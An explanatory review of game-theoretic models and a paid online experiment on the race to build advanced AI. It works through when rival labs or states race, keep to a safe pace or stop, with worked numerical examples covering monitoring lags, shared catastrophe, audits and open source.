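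The outcome is less extreme when a small edge matters less. In the 2025 model, the benefit of loosening restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement is less likely to change the winner in a crowded field. Two rivals are therefore the most dangerous number when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The number of players has the opposite effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn co-wrote a year later. Firms in that model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, while restrictions in the 2025 model take no resources to impose. Whether merging labs would make the race safer therefore depends on which model describes the industry better.

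### One decision, made once

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games, in which developers make "once-and-for-all decisions". Each developer chooses without seeing the others' choices and cannot revise its own afterwards.

One-time models leave out much of what rivals do in a real race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous equilibrium gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. But teams that could watch each other this closely could also threaten to match any cut, or restore their precautions when a rival did. Neither response is possible in a one-time game. The order of moves also matters. In Polborn's model, it is always an equilibrium for every player to choose no restrictions, but Polborn notes that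 only the safest equilibrium would remain if the players moved one after another.

No team can decide against building, either. In *Racing to the Precipice* some team always finishes, and even a team with *s* = 1 builds the AI. The model has no counterpart to LeCun's developer, who realizes that a system isn't safe and doesn't build it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model can't stay out of the race, and they observe that most real states have never started a nuclear weapons programme. They also treat decisiveness as fixed, although in their own account of the atomic bomb it rose as the work went on.

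Fudenberg and Koh instead model two firms that can watch each other's progress and speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In this model, fear of a shared disaster can sometimes keep both firms to a safe pace.

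## When profit-seeking firms can hold each other to a safe pace

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Racing for one unit of time adds one unit of capability. The model also includes a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

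There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above the threshold there is a risk, which may rise but never falls as that firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. In this model, a firm paces when it moves at speed *g* and stays exactly level with the threshold.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). Here α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β is how fast they shrink with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

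### A worked example

As an illustration, let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and let the hazard be 0.9 per unit of time everywhere above the threshold. The unit of time is arbitrary. At this hazard, the chance of disaster within one unit is 59 per cent.

Profits that start at 1 and grow at a rate *x* are worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today, and a constant hazard has the same effect as slower growth. If both firms pace, each gains 2 × 0.5 from its own progress and loses 1 × 0.5 to its rival's, so its profits grow at 0.5 and are worth 1/2.5 = 0.400. If both race, each firm's profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1, but the hazard of 0.9 reduces the effective growth rate to 0.1, so the profits are worth 1/2.9 = 0.345.

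The same arithmetic gives the payoffs when one firm races and the other paces forever. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| A races | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

If each firm had to pick one speed at the start and keep it, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would be more profitable whatever the rival did.

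But these firms can respond to each other as they go. Suppose each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as both always have, and races forever once either has broken it. A firm that speeds up then sets off a race at once, and its expected payoff is 0.345 instead of 0.417, so it does better to keep to the safe pace. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, even though carrying out the threat hurts both firms.

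Fudenberg and Koh show that a more forgiving rule also works. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Once both firms are level at the threshold, they go back to pacing.

### Three ranges of hazard

Whether restraint can last depends on two comparisons. Firms that race together instead of pacing together add (1 − *g*)(α − β) to their profit growth and take on the hazard. A firm that races alone, against a rival that never responds, adds (1 − *g*)α and takes on the same hazard. These two amounts are the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem.

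| Hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

When the hazard rises with distance, the theorem uses the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. If that value is *R*, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β). "Stable" here means that neither firm can gain by changing its strategy from any position the two could be in, including those where one is ahead.

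The claim that self-interest prevents disaster is weakest in the low range of hazards. At a hazard of 0.4, racing together is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing together 0.400. Both firms therefore prefer to race, even though a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster. Their profits grow so fast if they survive that the growth outweighs the rising chance of earning nothing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, no strategy, however elaborate, can produce anything but a race when they start level on the threshold.

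In the high range, self-interest deters firms from racing, as LeCun expects. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm that raced alone would get only 0.370 even if its rival never responded, so it would keep pacing without any threat.

Both outcomes are stable at 0.9, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one occurs. This is a trust dilemma, and remarks by two lab leaders in January 2026 fit it well. At the World Economic Forum, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Nobody has measured the hazard or the other quantities in the theorem, so it can't be used to tell which range the real labs are in.

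### Slowing down alone

Suppose one firm is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. It slows to the safe pace, and the rival, still racing, draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader is safe in the meantime, but its profits stop growing because the rival's progress cancels out its own. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins in, slowing down first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

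If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader should therefore try it if it thinks the chance of the rival doing so is above about 17 per cent. The threshold is low because a failed attempt lowers the leader's value by only 1.5 per cent. A leader that has a small lead and can watch its rival is well placed to slow down first.

Without a lead, the attempt is much less attractive. A firm that is level with its rival doesn't reduce the danger at all by slowing down, because the rival then sets the frontier. If it kept pacing while the rival raced forever, it would get 0.256. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the lab employees' petition, describes the same problem as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

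Models differ on how much rivals would slow down if one firm did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the first firm's commitment is credible. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way to it, so risk falls by less than it would if all three adopted that pace.

If the two firms are level but have already passed the threshold, they can pause until safety catches up, but during the pause they bear the full hazard and their profits don't grow. In the example, pausing beats racing only if the pause lasts less than about 0.12 units of time. Firms that would need a longer pause would rather race, even though they would have kept to the safe pace if they had started on it.

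Firms that cooperate do not always cooperate on safety, either. Fudenberg and Koh describe cases in which two firms do better by taking turns to race while the other waits than by pacing. This requires the discount rate and hazard to add up to less than α, which they do not in the example. Where the condition holds, two firms that trusted each other completely might agree to take turns, which would be profitable but dangerous.

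### Hidden progress

The threat of a race deters a firm only if its rival will notice in time. Labs can use a model internally for months before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between when a firm develops a model and when the model becomes public, earns money and creates danger.

A firm can now race for *L* units of time before its rival finds out. By then it has gained a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and the rival can't close this gap because both firms have the same top speed. In the example, cheating is worth

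1/2.4 − exp(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

The value of cheating rises with the lag, from 0.345 with no lag, the value of an open race, to 0.417 if the rival never responds. It equals 0.400, the value of pacing, when exp(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, so *L* is about 0.61. Pacing can last if the rival's progress becomes visible sooner than that. If it takes longer, each firm gains by cheating even if it fully expects the other to be honest. At a lag of 0.61, the cheater would be earning 84 per cent more than by pacing when its rival's faster models first reached the market.

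A hazard above 1.0 makes pacing possible at any lag, because a firm gains nothing by cheating even if nobody ever notices. But when development is hidden, a high hazard doesn't guarantee restraint, because mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every hazard. As explained above, two firms that start level have no reason to slow down if each expects the other to race.

In the lag model, a hidden AI system is harmless until release. If a lab could lose control of a system it was only using internally, cheating would be riskier for the cheater, but the rival would also be in danger from a system it didn't know about.

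Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such evaluators employee-like access, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The LessWrong post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* goes further and considers giving labs access to each other's internal models. The lab with the best coding model would then gain no edge by using it to automate AI research, since its rivals could use it too. Each lab would therefore have less reason to invest in such models.

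Rivals may also have to notice secret work sooner as a pause goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries whose computing power keeps growing while they hold back. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips. Inspections that were quick enough at the start might then be too slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a fixed top speed, so the tolerable lag in noticing never shrinks.

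### Doubts about the rival

So far each firm has known that the other is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what happens when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. In this companion paper's slightly different set-up, firms develop at full speed until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. The danger comes only from further development, so it disappears once both have stopped. A firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped.

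The paper's example has a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. With an average delay of two units of time, its formulas give these results:

| Chance each firm gives the other of being rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or never stop |
| Above 17% | Rational firms may still stop at once, and an endless race between two of them becomes less likely as trust rises |

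If each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 per cent. That little trust is enough in this example because, for each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever only about 1.2. If the gap were smaller, the firms would need more trust in each other.

Faster news of what a rival is doing does not always help here. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news takes three units of time on average, the two can stop together. If it takes one unit, they race to certain disaster, because each loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and so neither stops. If it takes half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, since a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to see this and follow quickly.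 Moderate improvements in monitoring could therefore make matters worse between firms that deeply distrust each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can speed up again and neither doubts that the other is rational, faster news never makes it harder to hold a safe pace.

### Patience and faster safety research

Anything that makes pacing less costly compared with racing widens the range in which pacing is stable. The most direct way is to speed up safety research, because firms that stay level with the threshold give up less growth when it rises faster. With a hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, only racing is stable if *g* is below 0.1, both racing and pacing are stable between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is stable above 0.55.

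However, if the hazard starts at zero and rises gently enough with distance, racing remains stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Patience helps only if the hazard rises as firms go further. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect the comparison between racing and pacing, because it reduces the value of both alike. With a rising hazard, the worst danger comes late in the race, and patient firms give it more weight. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, and the effective hazard is 0.9 when *r* is 3. If *r* is 2, the same formula gives about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff of 1.0, so racing is no longer stable.

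It isn't clear how patient the labs are. AP reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, and that OpenAI had postponed its listing until after the end of the year while it continued its safety work. If shareholders made a lab care more about the next few quarters, its commitment to a shared pace would be weaker under this model.

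### How much depends on the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for why an open race stops extends to any number of firms, so having more than two frontier labs need not prevent restraint. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that they are in the same position. The argument fails if one firm is irrational or hides its progress, which becomes more likely as the number of firms grows. In Gan's model, extra labs make each one race harder, and most of the racing comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

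The firms in the example also know the hazard and agree on it, unlike real labs. Suppose instead that firm A believes the hazard is 0.9 and firm B believes it is 0.4. B then thinks racing together is worth 0.417 and pacing together 0.400. A can't deter B by threatening to race, because B prefers racing together to pacing together. The less worried firm therefore decides whether the pace holds, even if its estimate is wrong.

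Pacing is also safe in this model, since the hazard is zero at the threshold. If pacing carried a hazard, firms would weigh it against the hazard from racing. In the example, a racing hazard of 0.9 would no longer deter them once the pacing hazard was above 0.4. A developer who thinks catastrophe is likely at any speed has less reason to slow down than one who thinks a slower pace would be safe.

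Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at a speed the firms cannot change. In Gan's takeoff model, safety knowledge depends partly on the share of its computing power that a lab gives to safety research. Half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so a lab that quadruples its usual share learns 1.5 times as fast. If labs could raise the threshold in this way, doing so might be better than pausing. But each lab would use its own computing power for research that also benefits its rivals, so it would probably do too little. And if safety researchers need access to the most advanced models to make progress, holding back capabilities could also slow the threshold's rise.

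A disaster costs these firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. It would also be easier if the people in charge counted their own deaths. The firms are also risk-neutral, so they treat a doubling of profits as twice as good. Jones's calculations suggest that owners who are already rich would not, and such owners would hold back at levels of risk that a profit-maximizing firm would accept.

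Finally, no firm can win the race permanently in this model. Profits grow smoothly with capability, and a leader that pauses can always resume at the same top speed as its rival. If the first firm to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead, the threat of a future race would not deter cheating, because the cheater would already have won. The tolerable lag would then depend on how long a hidden lead took to become decisive, which could be much shorter than the time it took to become profitable.

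## Why a catastrophe shared by all may fail to slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026), a finance academic, models a race that one side can win permanently. Two rivals can both deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Tan has the United States and China in mind, and concludes that the size of a possible catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy, even if it would kill everyone.

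### How the loss cancels

Let *V* be the value of an AGI that works as intended, *I* the cost of deploying it and *p* the probability that it causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe costs each side *D*, whoever caused it. Otherwise the follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*

follower: *S*(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

Each side wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss *pD* is part of both payoffs, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and the condition becomes

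*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)).

Tan thinks the winner would take nearly everything, which makes *S* about zero and the condition *V* > *I*/(1 − *p*).

In an invented example, *I* is 1, *p* is 20 per cent and *D* is 10. Each side then deploys once *V* exceeds 1.25. If *V* is 2, leading is worth 1.6 − 2 − 1 = −1.4 and following is worth −2. As in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, both sides would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If *D* were 100, leading would be worth −19.4 and following −20, so leading would still be better by 0.6.

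A developer with no rival would wait until *V* exceeded (*I* + *pD*)/(1 − *p*), which is 3.75 when *D* is 10. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region", because both sides deploy there at an expected loss. When *D* is 100, the top of the range rises to 26.25. Tan emphasises that the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, but the bottom stays at 1.25, so nobody deploys any sooner. Instead, more of the deployments that would have happened anyway are made at an expected loss.

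### The assumption about the rival

The follower's payoff includes *pD* only because the rival deploys if the player doesn't. Tan makes this assumption deliberately, and contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon wrote for RAND in 2025, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the gain from going first. Their players decide whether to start racing, whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way, and he treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

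We can test how much depends on this. As before, let *q* be the probability that the rival will hold back if the player does. Holding back is then worth −(1 − *q*)*pD* when *S* is zero, and the player deploys only if

*V* > (*I* + *qpD*) / (1 − *p*).

With *I* at 1 and *p* at 20 per cent, the player deploys when *V* is above these values:

| Chance that the rival holds back | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
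|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 100% | 3.75 | 26.25 | 251.25 |

Tan's result holds only in the top row. If *D* is 1,000, even a player who is 90 per cent sure that the rival will deploy needs a prize 21 times as large before deploying. A larger loss also means that a player needs less trust in the rival to hold back. At a *V* of 2, the player holds back if *q* is above 30 per cent when *D* is 10, and above 3 per cent when *D* is 100.

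A low *q* is more plausible than it may seem, for two reasons. First, *q* has to cover the whole period in which deployment is possible, because a rival that waits a month and then deploys hasn't held back. Second, if there are several rivals, all of them have to hold back. Tan argues that his result extends to any number of players because every payoff includes the loss, but the larger effect of adding players is on *q*.

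Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence also depends on *q*. He argues that a side that doesn't strike first in a nuclear standoff can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. His formula for that case matches the one in the bottom row of the table. His assumption about *q* also explains his prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. Such a "warning shot" would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, which makes no difference in the top row. The disaster would matter if it also convinced each side that the other had become more cautious.

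The cancellation also requires both sides to be equally dangerous. If the player's own risk is 20 per cent and the rival's is 30 per cent, leading reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, and the threshold at a *D* of 10 falls from 1.25 to zero. The player would deploy a worthless AGI just to stop the rival from deploying. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. If each side believes it is the safer one, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

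If the rival's risk is only 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 2.5 at a *D* of 10 and to 13.75 at a *D* of 100. A rival that deployed later might well be safer, since in Tan's model *p* falls with more time spent on safety research. But Tan uses the same *p* for both sides, so in his model letting the rival go first never reduces the risk.

In Polborn's model the loosest restrictions determine everyone's risk, so the loss cancels out of a player's decision whether to tighten its restrictions alone, as it does in Tan's model. But a player that loosens its restrictions beyond its rival's raises its own risk, so the loss counts. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth a tenth of the loss, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology. When their restrictions are equal, neither gains from loosening them slightly if each 1 per cent of loosening would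 lower the chance of survival by more than about 0.024 per cent. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad and the prize stayed the same, a drop of 0.0025 per cent would be enough. A bigger shared loss can therefore deter cautious players from loosening their restrictions, but it gives reckless players no reason to tighten theirs alone.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Part of the danger also cancels out in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research takes a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest. The race covers the "takeoff" from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months and stronger AI makes research more productive, so labs that spend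 half their computing power on research finish in 18 months.

If any of the three labs causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything they would have earned. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three such businesses. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55 per cent chance, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

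Danger from rivals' research reduces a lab's expected payoff by the same proportion whatever the lab does, so it doesn't affect the lab's choice. The lab does weigh the danger from its own research. But slowing down makes all three labs safer, and the lab counts only its own third of that benefit; the rest is the hazard externality.

Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 per cent, of which 0.25 points come from discounting and 2.5 from better odds of winning. The lab will delay a month only if doing so cuts its own total hazard over the takeoff by at least 0.0275. Since it counts only a third of the benefit, the cut summed over all three labs has to be about 0.083. Under a common rule, the labs would all arrive together, so none could improve its odds by hurrying. They would also count all of the danger, and would accept another month's delay for a cut of only 0.0025.

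Gan also removes the contest and the externality one at a time:

| What makes the labs hurry, besides discounting | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (the race) | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
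| Neither (a common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 12, which closes 91 per cent of that gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to every gain from speed, including the prize.

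The contest matters less when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the contest before the externality closes 69 per cent of the gap and removing it afterwards closes 20 per cent, an average of 44 per cent. The externality then accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest.

The common rule is extreme because it almost stops the labs' capability research and delays the end of takeoff by more than four years. If the delay could be at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 per cent, and the risk would still be 47 per cent.

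### One careful lab, open source and audits

When one lab alone adopts the common rule's 0.06 per cent share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 per cent to 35. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as when the rule binds everyone. If one lab cuts its share only to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do. But Gan finds that, with a smaller prize, rivals would speed up slightly when one lab slowed slightly.

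Gan gets a much better result from an idealised form of open source, in which every lab publishes each capability finding at once. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. The externality disappears too, because each lab's research now moves everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the full danger against its own gain from arriving sooner, and average research falls to the level of the common rule. The LessWrong proposal to give labs access to each other's internal models relies on a similar idea.

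Real releases would work less well. A lab that delayed publication would keep a head start until it published, and labs could keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the labs published, a possibility Gan's model leaves out.

Safety audits do not remove the labs' reason to race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan considers what would happen if such audits made every lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5. The labs would respond by raising capability research to the remaining 75 per cent, and the risk would be 53.6 per cent. With the same share devoted to safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

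Gan also considers audits that make safety research 25 per cent more productive. The risk would fall from 75 per cent to 63 if the labs kept their old speed. But safer technology makes racing more attractive, so the labs speed up and the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the number of labs and the 75 per cent risk all come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals described as tentative in its subtitle. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research. Racing is therefore an input to the model, so the result isn't evidence that real labs are racing for the prize.

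This affects the 91 per cent figure in particular. At a 50 per cent research share, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 0.083. Discounting and the externality would make labs hurry only until the cut reached 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest, 91 per cent, to the contest. That share would also include the effect of any other motive for arriving early, such as prestige or fear of a foreign rival.

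The labs might also think the danger is much lower. If the risk at full speed were below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the externality alone would push labs past the 50 per cent share, and the prize would not be needed to explain it. Gan reports medians of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, although those surveys don't cover a takeoff at full speed.

How fast the labs race also depends on the strength of the contest. If it were half as strong, they would spend 8 per cent on research and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as strong, they would spend 95 per cent and the risk would be 81 per cent. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size, because in every case Gan reports, the labs race faster than they would under a common rule.

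### Why restraint lasts in other models

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so labs can't punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can do both, which is how they keep to a safe pace when the hazard is high enough. Gan acknowledges that labs might behave differently if they could observe each other's leads and react.

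Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* gives the clearest contrast with Tan, because its firms also make an irreversible choice, but theirs is to stop. Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational. As a firm develops further, its profits grow, but so does the hazard. Eventually the hazard exceeds the profit growth a firm could get by continuing alone after its rival stopped at the same level of development. From then on, a firm that stops can expect its rival to see this and stop too, so neither continues.

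This limit depends on the size of the danger. In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a prize and the hazard rises exponentially. If the hazard starts at 0.2, the race ends after at most 3.5 units of time. If it starts at 0.4, the limit is 1.7 units, and at 0.8 the firms stop immediately. As in Tan's model, the firms lose the same future profits in a disaster whoever causes it, but here the loss doesn't cancel out of a firm's decision, because stopping makes the rival stop too.

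It cancels again if the rival takes too long to find out that a firm has stopped. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate *Racing to Ruin*, two rational firms may race to certain disaster if that news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. That would be a very long delay, since a race in that example lasts only one unit on average before disaster.

| Model | What a rival does after one side holds back | Whether one side can win for good | Effect of greater danger |
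|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploys anyway | Yes | None on when they deploy |
| Gan | Keeps to the share it has chosen | One lab wins the prize, but the others keep their businesses | Slows the labs, though each counts only a third of the danger it creates |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | May slow down, or race until level | No | Makes a safe pace stable, and then rules out racing |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Stops when it finds out, if the danger is high enough | No | Ends the race sooner |

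These differences could correspond to different stages of the same race. While AGI is still some way off, labs can speed up or slow down and watch each other's releases, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan's assumptions fit better at the end, when one deployment might decide the outcome before a rival could respond. He accepts that restraint is possible earlier. If monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could weigh the danger as a lone developer would. But once the rival gets close, the side that is behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

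Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with a promise to share the gains. In the example with *D* at 10, giving the follower 40 per cent of the value raises the deployment threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two sides together. Making the leader liable for twice *D* would have the same effect, but Tan concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe.

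## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

The models so far mostly assume that the players calculate well, but real people might be more or less careful than that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to run rival companies in an online game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test on the rules. Finishers received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on how they played.

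### The rules

Each participant plays a company that races one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, and then each sees what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Safe also costs a point, so Unsafe earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does:

| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
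|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60 per cent and the winner chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds, the chance is 40 per cent. A company that loses the race never suffers a setback, and it keeps the points from its rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups of participants.

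### What two fixed strategies predict

Suppose each company must choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, and let *p* be the maximum risk. With nine rounds on average, two Safe companies tie and get 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two Unsafe companies also tie, but each keeps its 50 + 18 points only if it escapes a setback, so each expects 68(1 − *p*) points. If one company is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe one gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points and the Unsafe one expects (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − *p*) = 121.6(1 − *p*).

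Safe is the best reply to Safe if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least 0.515. Unsafe is the best reply to Unsafe if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which means *p* is at most 0.921. Only mutual Unsafe is stable when *p* is below 0.515, both outcomes are stable when *p* is between 0.515 and 0.921, and only mutual Safe is stable when *p* is above 0.921.

These are a company's expected points under the three maximum risks in the experiment:

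| Maximum risk | Both Safe | You alone Unsafe | Rival alone Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two companies that race do slightly better than two that hold back, so they have no reason to want a pause. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, a range the experiment did not cover. At 60 and 90 per cent it is a trust dilemma. At 60 per cent, a company should choose Safe only if it thinks its rival is more than 68 per cent likely to do the same, while at 90 per cent a 3 per cent chance is enough.

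### Copying the rival

Real players can change their minds during the race, so always choosing Safe is a poor strategy. A rival can choose Unsafe once against such a company and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum risk, that single choice carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback but raises the rival's expected score from 59 points to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the other company's last move, one starting with Safe and one with Unsafe. When all four strategies are available, the stable outcomes at 10 and 60 per cent contain only strategies that start with Unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy. Two companies that do this stay Safe throughout and get 59 each. Their strategy resembles that of the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which each keep to a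 safe pace as long as the other does.

A company that starts Safe and then copies the other company's moves also does well against a reckless rival. It stays half a step behind, so it loses the race but never risks a setback. Over nine rounds it collects 16.6 points, more than twice the 6.8 it could expect by racing all out. Losing on purpose would not help if the rival's setback destroyed both companies.

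### What people did

Participants were much less sensitive to risk than any of this would suggest. The third column below gives the predictions that *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports for the main settings of a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The last column covers choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Stable with two fixed strategies | Predicted Unsafe choices | People's Unsafe choices |
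|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mutual Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Mutual Safe or mutual Unsafe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Mutual Safe or mutual Unsafe | 2% | 56% |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. The population model roughly matches the data only if its players copy success less reliably and try other strategies at random more often.

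The drop from 64 to 56 per cent is the only sign that the size of the risk mattered, and it is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. About 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The drop is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

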